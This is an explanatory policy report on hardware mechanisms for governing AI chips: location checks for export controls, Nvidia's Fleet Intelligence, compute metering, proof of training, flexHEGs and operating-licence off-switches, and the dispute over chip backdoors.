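The main argument for the act is that export controls depend on knowing where chips end up, and BIS has no reliable way to find out. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued on 3 December that every chip leaving the United States should have tracking that shows which country it reaches. The act only requires checking whether a chip has gone to a forbidden country, so the limited precision of pings is a small problem.

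The act might also benefit exporters. The department's first report to Congress must include any recommendations for allowing exports of chips with security mechanisms to more countries. Exporters might then be able to sell buyers in countries that the US government considers risky chips that those buyers cannot get today.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

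Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the act, gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the measures. They never put this in writing, he said, but their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

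Foster wants the act to pass, and nobody else has publicly confirmed what Nvidia's staff said. His account is plausible, though, because a prototype of ping-based verification has already run on an H100. Even if it is accurate, engineers' belief that they can build a function does not show that it will work reliably in thousands of data centres.

The association's three adjectives are not equally accurate. Locating a computer by timing its replies is not new, although using the method on AI chips is new. "Untested" fairly describes large-scale ping-based checks. "Infeasible" is the hardest to defend, at least as a description of the June text, which would accept an audit or a US company's statement instead of a ping.

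The cost of location checks is a more serious objection than the claim that they are impossible. Landmark servers and firmware would cost little compared with the chips, but companies would have to investigate failed checks, keep records and deal with foreign privacy laws. The June text requires the department to analyse the costs before proposing a rule and to explain how the rule would work in countries that restrict the movement of data.

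### Nvidia's path to compulsory checks

While the association was opposing the bill, Nvidia was developing a tool with some of the functions the bill would require. Nvidia announced the tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and let customers choose whether to install it. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but declined to say whether it could prevent smuggling.

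On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that the tool would become compulsory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that customers can use the tool to prove the identity and location of their chips, and that the records are used in BIS audits. Nvidia also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

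Owners can decline to install the voluntary version, and making it mandatory removes that weakness. Other weaknesses remain, such as the reliance on customers to enter place names themselves and the lack of firmware checks on the H100. Nvidia's method of timing replies doesn't rely on the customer's word, but Nvidia runs the servers, which creates the conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid.

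The requirement also applies only to companies that rent out GPUs, so it doesn't cover a foreign manufacturer or university that buys chips for its own use. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but the estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 is more than four times that number.

A company policy is also easier to change than a law. Nvidia can refuse to supply a neocloud that breaks the policy, but it can also grant exceptions or drop the policy when political pressure eases. Under Huizenga's amendment, breaking the rules would count as violating the main US export-control law and carry that law's penalties. The amendment would also cover chips from Nvidia's competitors.

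Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. In his written statement, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that the company had developed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He promised to share information with the government.

Huang also said that Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board had set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. According to Stanciuc, the compliance officer will report to both Huang and the board. Reporting to the board matters because the officer may have to recommend turning down sales that the chief executive wants.

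The statement also shows how much Nvidia has relied on its own judgement of customers. Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. If the government's suspicions about Megaspeed are correct, that judgement was wrong. Regular signed replies from the chips would have given Nvidia evidence that did not depend on trusting the customer, but only about the chips' location.

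### Remote access

A Chinese company can use a chip without bringing it into China by renting computing power from a data centre abroad and sending its programs over the internet. In his opening statement at the hearing, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced US chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Reuters reported in November that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more Nvidia computing power abroad because they feared that Washington would tighten the rules.

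Distance is little obstacle to using AI chips in another country. Light takes about 38 milliseconds to travel from Shanghai to Singapore and back through fibre, a delay that a person typing commands would barely notice. It also makes almost no difference to a training run that lasts for weeks, because the GPUs exchange their intermediate results inside the data centre.

A location check can't detect this use, because the landmark server times only the trip between itself and the chip, not the trip between the chip and its user. A GPU in Singapore would reply to the server just as quickly whether its user was in Singapore or Shanghai.

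The chip has no information about this either, because the commands it receives don't identify the person who wrote the program. The cloud company has the customer's account, payment details and internet addresses, but even these may identify only an intermediary.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department adopted a rule on remote access. Al-Eqtisadiah describes it as a first step towards keeping Chinese companies from using chip clusters that can train advanced AI models, and says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work. Nvidia says it applies the department's remote access rules worldwide and supports efforts in Congress to give them a basis in law, which the department could not repeal on its own.

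The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give the department tools to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips by renting data centres abroad. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the three bills in the planned defence package, also contains provisions against remote use.

Huizenga's amendment mostly leaves remote use to these other measures. The department's first assessment would look for ways to verify whether someone has illegally diverted "or accessed" a chip, but the requirement that follows mentions only diversion. If the Secretary chose to keep a record of each chip's current user, that record could help enforce limits on remote use, as long as cloud companies reported who their customers really were.

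Rules on location and rules on remote access also affect each other, because Chinese companies can either smuggle chips or rent them abroad. If a regulator enforced only the location checks and smuggling became harder, some of the demand would probably shift to renting, and enforcing only the remote access rule would probably shift some of it to smuggling.

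## Checking what chips are used for

A chip can stay in the right country, run genuine firmware and still do work that a law or treaty forbids. To show that its chips have not done such work, an AI developer might have to prove how much computation it used, whether the chips were training a model or serving one (running a finished model to answer users), which model they ran, and that its records cover all its chips.

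Some rules already depend on the first claim. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications). A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that training computation was the most suitable measure for deciding which models deserve closer scrutiny. Both rules relied on developers' own figures, and Samar Ansari of the University of Chester points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that neither came with an independent technical check.

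*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, by Aidan O'Gara and colleagues, lists four mechanisms that could help: signed certificates about training and serving, checks on which chips are connected, location verification, and licences that a chip would need in order to run. Certificates and connection checks are the most directly relevant to the four claims. Other researchers propose collecting the evidence outside the chip. The table shows both options, with the closed components that a verifier would have to trust if the evidence came from the chip.

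| Claim | Evidence from the chip | Evidence from outside | Closed components to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much computation | A signed count of operations | Electricity use, logs of chip-hours | Counters and the firmware that reads them |
| Training or serving | Activity of the chip's cores and memory | Electricity use, network traffic | Firmware and driver that report the activity |
| Which model | Signed fingerprints of the model and its data | Repeating part of the work on another computer | Firmware and driver that find the model in memory |
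| No chips left out | A signed list of connected chips | Chip registers, inspections, electricity use | Interconnect software and the firmware behind it |

### How much computation

Metering means keeping a tamper-resistant record of how much computation a chip has done. In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip counts clock cycles or another sign of activity, and a protected area inside it signs the total with the chip's private key, as it does for attestation.

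The cheapest way to build a meter would be to adapt the H100's existing counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses and NVLink traffic. Ansari considers this the weakest way to check on a dishonest owner, because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and firmware can access them. The verifier would have to trust the closed firmware to report the counts correctly. Nvidia would also have to change the full version of confidential computing, which switches these counters off.

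Another design spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each tracking how much computation the owner may still do. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all of them would use about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave enough room for protection against physical attacks.

The arithmetic behind a threshold is simple. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of what an H100 can do in theory with 16-bit numbers. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes

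10^26 / (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days,

or roughly 29,000 chips for 100 days. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for V3 would need almost four years at this rate.

A verifier can use the same calculation to find an upper limit on the number of operations without a meter. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at full theoretical speed for 100 days could not reach 10^26 operations with 16-bit numbers, but it could with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast. A rule therefore has to specify whether an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. If they count differently, a meter has to distinguish them.

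Electricity use gives a rougher estimate. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 29,000 of them need up to about 20 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. A 20-megawatt load is hard to hide from a power company, but the company can't tell from its meter whether the chips are running AI or a climate simulation.

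### Training or serving

A treaty might limit the training of new models but let companies keep serving the ones they have. To check compliance, a verifier could use workload classification, which infers the type of work from patterns in the measurements. O'Gara and colleagues write that training at the largest scale stands out because of the number of chips it uses, their steady high utilisation and the way they exchange data.

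Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using power consumption, network traffic and the activity of each chip's cores and memory. This result applies to cloud customers who cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who disguise their work. Even with honest customers, a classifier that wrongly flagged 5% of jobs that weren't AI training would produce 500 false alarms for every 10,000 such jobs.

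Readings of core and memory activity are telemetry, so they are only as reliable as Nvidia's firmware and driver and the operator's software. A verifier can measure electricity and network traffic without relying on any of these, but it must trust the meters and network equipment.

The distinction between training and serving is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and the training process rewards the good ones. Producing those answers is the same kind of work as answering a customer, so a chip that is helping to train a model may appear to be serving one.

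Labeling each job could resolve this when measurements can't. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job with its chip-hours, type of chip, owner and data. The log would also show whether the company later trains on a model's answers. Each company would publish a summary, for instance every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it. In an invented example, 64% of a company's computation goes to research that makes models more capable and 21% to serving customers, including 2% that the company later uses in training.

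This method requires no new function in the chip, but the auditor has to trust the company's logging system or find ways to test it.

### Which model ran

Safety tests apply to a particular model, so a regulator may need to know that the model a company serves is the one that was tested. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, proposes signed certificates that could show this. One certificate might confirm that a text came from a certain model and prompt, and another that a model came from certain code and data. Developers have already released a limited version as open-source software.

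The chip could identify a model by a hash of its weights, but the low-level software first has to work out which numbers in memory are the weights. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem when the owner has reason to hide which numbers they are. The verifier would also have to trust the firmware and driver that do the searching.

Proof of training takes a different approach, in which the verifier repeats part of the work:

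1. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals during training and records which data it used in between.
2. The verifier picks some intervals at random, starts from the saved weights and repeats the training with the same data.
3. The verifier checks whether the result is close to the next set of saved weights.

The two results may not match exactly, because rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers, and that order can vary. In a version that Yonadav Shavit proposed, firmware on the chips also records hashes of the weights during training. Inspectors can then compare the developer's history with the records on a sample of chips.

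Suppose a developer divides a run of 10^26 operations into 1,000 intervals and the verifier repeats 30 of them. If the developer has falsified 100 intervals, the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one. If the developer has falsified only ten, the chance is 26%. Repeating 30 intervals takes 3% of the original computation, which would still occupy about 870 chips for 100 days.

These chips would have to be in a data centre that both sides trust, because the developer will not hand its weights to a rival and the verifier will not accept a test that the developer could manipulate. If the verifier uses Nvidia chips to reproduce an Nvidia training run, it still depends on Nvidia. No existing scheme has been proven secure, and researchers have found that a verifier who simply repeats the training can accept false records, so the verifier would need further tests.

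Once both sides agree on which model they are discussing, confidential computing could let a regulator test it without seeing the weights. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

### Whether any chips were left out

An accurate record of 20,000 chips does not rule out forbidden work on another 10,000 in the next building. Baker and colleagues distinguish the problem of unreported work in data centres that the verifier knows about from the problem of data centres that it doesn't know about.

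For known data centres, the verifier can compare the reported work with the total capacity. A company with 30,000 chips has three million chip-days available in 100 days. If its records account for only one million, the other two million would be enough for about 7 × 10^25 operations at the rate used above. Some chips will have been idle because they were spares, under repair or in new racks not yet in use. Dean and Larsen put idle capacity at 7% in their example. Power readings can help check whether chips reported as idle really were, because an idle chip should use little electricity.

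The verifier also needs to know which chips worked together. A cluster's management software already shows this, but the owner runs that software. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the processor in each server detects only its own connections, while network cards and switches detect only the devices attached to them. No single component is therefore sure to detect every connection in the cluster.

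One proposal is to encrypt all traffic between chips and give the keys only to chips on a list, so that no other chip could take part in the work. The verifier would have to trust the chips' encryption circuits and the closed software that runs the interconnect. The list would also need regular updates, since chips in large clusters often fail.

A list for one cluster may still miss part of a training run. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to ten billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. The largest models have far more parameters, and it is unclear whether this method would work for them.

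Finding hidden data centres depends mainly on chip registries, inspections and satellite images, including infrared images that show heat. The search would have to extend well beyond the best-known companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading AI labs together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

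*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by James Petrie and colleagues, proposes a single device, a flexHEG, to address all four claims. Each AI chip and its memory would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions would pass through the guarantee processor on their way in or out. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys inside.

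The guarantee processor would produce signed receipts. Suppose three chips contribute X, Y and Z operations to the same result. Their guarantee processors each issue a receipt, and another processor combines the receipts into a statement that the result took X + Y + Z operations. The receipts also record where each contribution came from, so that no work is counted twice. At the end of training, the chain of receipts leads back to the random numbers the model started with. The developer could then show a regulator a single signed statement that training took fewer than 10^26 operations, without revealing the exact number or anything about the model's design.

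Receipts could also include hashes of the training data or describe how a company serves its model. A developer would prove that it had not secretly trained a large model by presenting receipts that accounted for the full capacity of its data centres. One open problem is that computation can enter training as data, for example when a model learns from text that took another model a great deal of computation to produce. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably solvable.

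Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor's circuits and code to be public, so that even rival states could examine them. A verifier would then have to trust the AI chip's closed firmware less, but would still have to confirm that the processors in use matched the published design.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers several ways to build such a system, including new chips, additions to existing ones, firmware changes and a different use of the network card. Petrie and colleagues also suggest studying whether processors already in AI hardware could serve this purpose after a firmware update. They would encourage companies to publish the designs of existing modules, such as Nvidia's GPU System Processor. Any such update to today's Nvidia chips would need Nvidia's signature.

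According to Ansari, nobody has manufactured a flexHEG or tested one against physical attacks. Nobody has published an estimate of how much a chip would slow down if all its data went through a second processor. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect strong physical security to take several years. They also acknowledge that the device could not recognise a user's intentions. A program that searches software for weaknesses does the same calculations whether its user wants to repair the weaknesses or exploit them.

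### On the chip or outside it

A developer with something to hide can choose which of the four claims to falsify, so a system of checks is only about as strong as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend several independent sets of checks, which they call layers, each covering all four claims.

They find that checks run on the chip itself offer the most transparency, because the chip handles the code and data directly, but that these checks face "severe, unsolved" security problems. The same chip would have to do the work and report on it. Stronger security could delay the chip or slow it down, and customers mostly pay for speed. In an agreement between the United States and China, each side might also distrust chips that the other had designed or made.

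Firmware updates can correct some mistakes, but not flaws in the circuits. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They also cite an Intel report listing 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies.

They also criticize leading AI chips, including Nvidia's, for having no separate area used only for security. The H100's FSP and SEC2 are security processors, but Nvidia has published too little about them for outsiders to judge easily how well they would resist a dishonest owner.

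Two of the proposed layers use separate devices. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data travelling between chips or servers, and the verifier would check whether it fits the work the company reported. Analog sensors would measure power, temperature or electromagnetic signals to estimate how much work the chips did, and the verifier would repeat parts of that work to check the details. Both sides could inspect these devices before installation. Engineers could design the devices purely for security and attach many to chips already in use.

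The drawback is less precision, because the devices measure what happens inside the chip only indirectly. Small amounts of unreported work could go undetected within the margin of error. The most thorough taps would also require changes to the links between chips, which are proprietary and sometimes in the same package as the chip. Checking every chip closely might take millions of devices.

The two approaches can also interfere with each other. Encrypting the links, as Nvidia does on Blackwell in confidential-computing mode, protects a model from theft and could help prove which chips took part in a training run. But a tap could then read the traffic only if the chips' owner shared the key. A regulator that wanted taps would have to agree with Nvidia and the owner on who holds the keys.

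The remaining three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. They rely on people and need no new chips. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google named 1,254 to Gemini, so many people might know about a secret project or about tampering with the technical checks. That number could fall as AI systems take over more of the research.

### How close the methods are to use

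Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how ready they are. Some appear at more than one level because a simple version is ready before a secure one. The table gives examples from each level.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, workload classification for cooperative customers, power monitoring, inspections, export controls, suspending cloud accounts |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers, ping-based location verification, chip registers |
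| Needs research and development | Metering, proof of training, flexHEGs, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only with cryptographic approval from several parties |

Most mechanisms that are usable now either monitor chips from outside or enforce rules through administration. Physical inspection is the only currently usable mechanism that Ansari classes as verification. These mechanisms may be enough for a government that regulates companies on its own territory and can punish those that lie. Rival states would need stronger proof, and most methods that could provide it are still at the research stage.

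Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If development began at the end of 2026, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that governments can require such mechanisms only while a few countries control the manufacture of advanced chips, and that this control could weaken by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one.

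The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and chipmakers may have made more progress in private. At least one of the obstacles has become smaller. Ansari writes that confidential computing does not yet work across several GPUs, but Blackwell now protects data on the NVLink connections between them. A training run on tens of thousands of chips also uses the wider network between racks, so protecting the whole run is still harder than protecting one group of chips.

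Ansari advises governments to fund the research before they pass laws that depend on its success. A law requiring metering in 2027 would apply to chips that have no secure meter.

### What a count of computation still reveals

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). In a forum post, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and calls it bad news for proposed treaties that rely on checking computation. A reply notes that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

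A threshold of 10^26 would therefore have missed several of the most capable models of 2026, even with a perfect meter in every chip. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, fell outside the rules because they relied on this threshold alone. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. In the earlier example, a run of that size takes only 2,900 chips for 100 days, so many more owners would have enough chips to need checking.

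The count for a single model has also become less informative. The training done before the final adjustments used to account for 90 to 99% of the computation used to train a model, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also use computation for reinforcement learning, producing artificial training data, and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. A meter would record all these operations, but someone would still have to decide which ones to count toward which model.

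A regulator could measure capability more directly. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. But this measure leaves out what the model learns in reinforcement learning. To check the reported loss, a verifier would have to run the model on an agreed text, so it would need proof that it had the right version more than it would need a count of operations.

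A chip count still gives an upper limit on the computation an owner could have done. Someone with 500 chips cannot complete a run of 10^26 operations in a year, even if they lie about how they used the chips. The count can't show that the models they trained are harmless, and as methods improve, the same amount of computation can produce more capable models.

Tracking a company's total computation may be more useful than counting the operations used for any one model. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Such a run would be less than 2% of that spending. Much of the rest pays for serving customers and for experiments that lead to better models.

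Dean and Larsen want companies to slow down by moving computation away from those experiments. In their example, research on more capable models falls from 66% of a company's computation to 20%, and the published totals would show the change even if each training run were small. Anthropic has voluntarily started publishing how it allocates its computation. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company also says it plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data.

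Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, but they estimate that extra auditing could reduce the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. An error of that size would hardly obscure a fall from 66% to 20%. But for a company with 100,000 chips, 6% of the computation over 100 days is about 2 × 10^25 operations, enough to hide two training runs at the threshold Anthropic recommends.

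## Operating licences, off-switches and the dispute over backdoors

Checks on a chip's location or workload only produce evidence, which a regulator or court must then act on. Some researchers want chips to enforce rules directly, by stopping when their owner has no permission to use them. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed this in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report from CNAS. A regulator could use the function against an owner who obtained chips in breach of export controls or refused a legally required check. Opponents call such functions kill switches or backdoors.

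### What makes a function a backdoor

An off-switch is any function that can stop a chip from working. An operating licence is a time-limited cryptographic permission, and the chip stops or slows down without it. A kill switch lets someone other than the user disable a chip remotely. A backdoor is a hidden way to get into a system without going through its normal security.

People often use "backdoor" and "kill switch" interchangeably. A function must be secret to count as a backdoor, but it counts as a kill switch if someone other than the user can trigger it remotely, whether or not it is secret. The user's agreement changes neither label, though a buyer who knowingly accepted a kill switch has less cause for complaint than one who discovers it later.

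Most phones have a remote wipe, which lets owners erase a lost phone from another device. The function is public and optional, and the owner triggers it, so it is neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. On a work phone, the employer may be able to trigger the wipe, which makes it much closer to a kill switch, even if the employee agreed to it.

Some laptops contain something similar in their firmware. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) quotes the security company Absolute, which says that its anti-theft technology is in more than 600 million devices. Once someone activates it, it keeps working even after the owner replaces the hard drive or updates the firmware. Absolute advertises the technology openly, but if a manufacturer activated it without telling the owner, most people would call it a backdoor.

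Chip makers also sell processors with some functions switched off, and unlock those functions by software when the customer pays. CNAS compares operating licences to the product keys of commercial software, and says that some companies already use such hardware licences. The buyer knows about the lock and agrees to the price. After a one-time payment the maker has no control over the feature, but with a subscription it can let the permission lapse, so the feature depends on an operating licence.

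A supplier can also refuse to provide signed updates. Nvidia's standard licence, for example, does not oblige the company to provide any. Withholding updates is not an off-switch, because the customer could keep using the chips. But the chips would keep any security flaws that Nvidia had fixed for everyone else, and newer drivers might not work with the old firmware.

| Function | Secret? | Has the user agreed? | Who can trigger it? | Term that fits |
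|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote wipe on a private phone | No | Yes | The owner | Off-switch |
| Chip feature sold by subscription | No | Yes, by subscribing | The chip maker | Operating licence for one feature |
| Withheld firmware updates | No | Yes, in the licence terms | The supplier | None of the four |
| Permission that a regulator must renew | No | Perhaps only as a condition of purchase | The regulator | Operating licence and, in effect, kill switch |
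| Hidden shutdown command | Yes | No | Anyone who has access to it | Backdoor and kill switch |

The term "kill switch" fits an operating licence that a regulator can decline to renew, although supporters of such licences sometimes object to it. If the regulator declines, the chip stops when its current licence runs out rather than immediately. James Petrie, who has published the two most detailed designs, calls both off-switches.

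### An off-switch in firmware

Petrie's earlier design would use security hardware that many AI chips already have. It is a simple form of "offline licensing", which Aarne and colleagues described in January 2024, as did a RAND group that included Gabriel Kulp and Lennart Heim. The chip needs no connection to the regulator, because a licence is a small file that can reach the chip by any route.

As Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes it, each licence names one chip and contains a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The regulator signs the licence with its private key. The matching public key is part of the chip's firmware, so the owner cannot replace it without breaking the manufacturer's signature. The chip then works as follows:

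1. At start-up, the chip verifies its firmware as usual and looks for a licence.
2. It checks the regulator's signature, the chip's identity and the licence number, which must be higher than that of any licence it has used before.
3. If the licence is valid, the chip records the number and adds the cycles to its allowance. If not, it asks for a licence and refuses to calculate anything.
4. The allowance falls as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

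Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip that runs at 1.8 billion cycles per second, roughly the speed of an H100, would use it up in

10^15 / (1.8 × 10^9) ≈ 560,000 seconds,

or about six and a half days. Clock cycles measure how long a chip has run, and say little about how much useful work it has done. That is enough here because the licence only has to turn the whole chip on or off.

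The design requires a chip that verifies its firmware, blocks a return to older versions that lack the licensing function, and has memory that keeps its contents without power and is hard for an outsider to alter. Nvidia's product brief for a version of the H100 describes the first two features. Petrie infers that the chip must have some secure memory, since it has to store the number of the oldest version it will accept.

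He does not know how much of that memory is free, but guesses tens or hundreds of bits. The number of free bits limits how often a regulator could issue licences. If a chip has 100 spare bits and each licence permanently uses one, the licences must last 18 days on average to cover five years. Longer licences mean less paperwork, but a regulator who wanted to stop a chip would have to wait longer. The owner would also lose more at each restart, because any unused allowance disappears when the chip loses power. A chip without suitable memory could instead request permission every time it started, with a new random number in each request.

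Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and could start using it within a year. Chips already sold could also receive the update, but their owners would have little reason to install it. He suggested that a government could require installation by law or make it a condition for buying more chips. The chip's attestation could then show the regulator that the owner had installed the new firmware and could not revert to the old version.

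The regulator would decide who received licences, because a manufacturer that refused a licence might lose a customer or attract bad publicity. The manufacturer could still distribute the licences through its own servers. As with location checks, the regulator could not introduce the system unless the manufacturer signed the firmware.

The firmware design is vulnerable to someone who can tamper with the hardware, so it would deter owners only if tampering were too expensive or unreliable to repeat on thousands of chips. Kulp, Heim and colleagues at RAND likewise advised designers to worry most about attacks that are cheap to repeat on a large scale. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also recommends firmware licences, along with geofencing. It says the licences should reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, as a supplement to export controls.

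### Thousands of security blocks

In the firmware design, one part of the chip controls whether the rest can run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading that control across thousands of small circuits, the security blocks whose size Ansari considered a weakness. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as sending a piece of data left or right. If even a few blocks don't allow their operations, the chip's calculations give wrong results. An owner without permission to run the chip would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging nearby circuits.

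Each block has its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. The block generates a random number, or nonce, and the chip's owner sends it to the authoriser, who might be a regulator or a group of governments. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, which then falls with each operation.

The nonce prevents an owner from using a licence twice. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each received two licences per block every day for five years, the authoriser would sign about 3.7 × 10^13 licences. With 128-bit nonces, the chance that a new nonce matched any earlier one would be around 1 in 10^25. This design therefore needs no permanent record of used licences, unlike the firmware design.

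Each block contains only a public key for checking signatures, so an intruder who examined the circuit would find nothing that could be used to forge a licence. Attestation, by contrast, relies on a private key inside the chip.

Petrie calls the arrangement a "deadman's switch", after the handle that a train driver has to keep holding for the train to move. The chip stops without permission, so it doesn't need a shutdown command, which nobody can reliably send to a smuggled chip in an unknown building with no internet connection.

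Authorisation could also require signatures from several parties, such as two governments that have signed a treaty. Petrie suggests that later versions might permit only approved work or certain models. That would require the blocks to recognise what the chip was running, which is much harder than counting operations.

The burden would fall mainly on the chip's designers. The blocks would take up very little space, but designers would have to fit thousands of them among circuits that are already tightly packed and precisely timed. A faulty block could stop a licensed customer from using the chip. The chip would also have to send out its nonces for each round of licences. Ten thousand nonces of 16 bytes come to only 160 kilobytes, but operators who isolate a data centre from outside networks may object to any regular output, since it could carry other information.

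Outsiders would have to examine the design and take apart a sample of finished chips to trust the system. Like any change to circuits, the blocks would also take years to reach most chips in use.

### What exists so far

Petrie reports no working version of either design. Many of the parts exist. Engineers have built signature-checking circuits with fewer than 9,000 logic gates and random-number generators with about 70 transistors, and chips like the H100 already verify their firmware. Nobody has shown that the parts would work together as an off-switch, or how long one would withstand tampering by a determined owner. Ansari also rates hardware off-switches as still needing research and development.

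The most similar design that has been demonstrated is the flexHEG, the tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. Its developers showed an early prototype in November 2024, but it was not ready for use, according to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*

Consumer products show that manufacturers can build functions that owners do not control. A later CNAS (2024) report gives the example of Apple's iPhone, whose hardware prevents owners from installing unauthorised apps. It also cites Google's remote verification of the chips in its own data centres. But a smuggler has far more reason to defeat an off-switch than an iPhone owner has to get round Apple's restrictions, because the smuggler might gain thousands of expensive AI chips and the iPhone owner only a few apps.

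### The limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has restricted the use of its own products before. In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up Nvidia graphics cards designed for games. Nvidia announced that a new card, the GeForce RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and run it at roughly half speed. The company sold a separate line of processors to miners.

*New Funding Round on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* cites Nvidia's restriction and the iPhone as existing uses of hardware to enforce rules. Nvidia wrote its rule for a whole product, and every card applied it automatically. The restriction was not a kill switch, because nobody could use it to disable a particular card. It was also not a backdoor, because Nvidia announced it before the card went on sale.

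The limit did not last, so it is evidence that a supplier can introduce such a restriction quickly, but not that it can maintain one against customers who would profit from removing it.

Petrie expects an operating licence to be simpler to build than the mining limit, because the chip would not have to identify its workload. A licence would also have a stricter default. The chip would stop if it failed to recognise a valid licence, whereas a card that failed to recognise mining ran at full speed. This would make a licence harder to evade, but its mistakes would do more harm to honest customers.

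### China's summons over the H20

Off-switches became a diplomatic issue in the summer of 2025. In mid-July, Nvidia said that the US government would let it resume selling the H20 in China. Nvidia had developed the H20, a Hopper chip with reduced performance, for China to comply with US export rules. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over concerns that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely (Fortune, 2025). The regulator told the company to explain the "backdoor safety risks" and hand over relevant documents.

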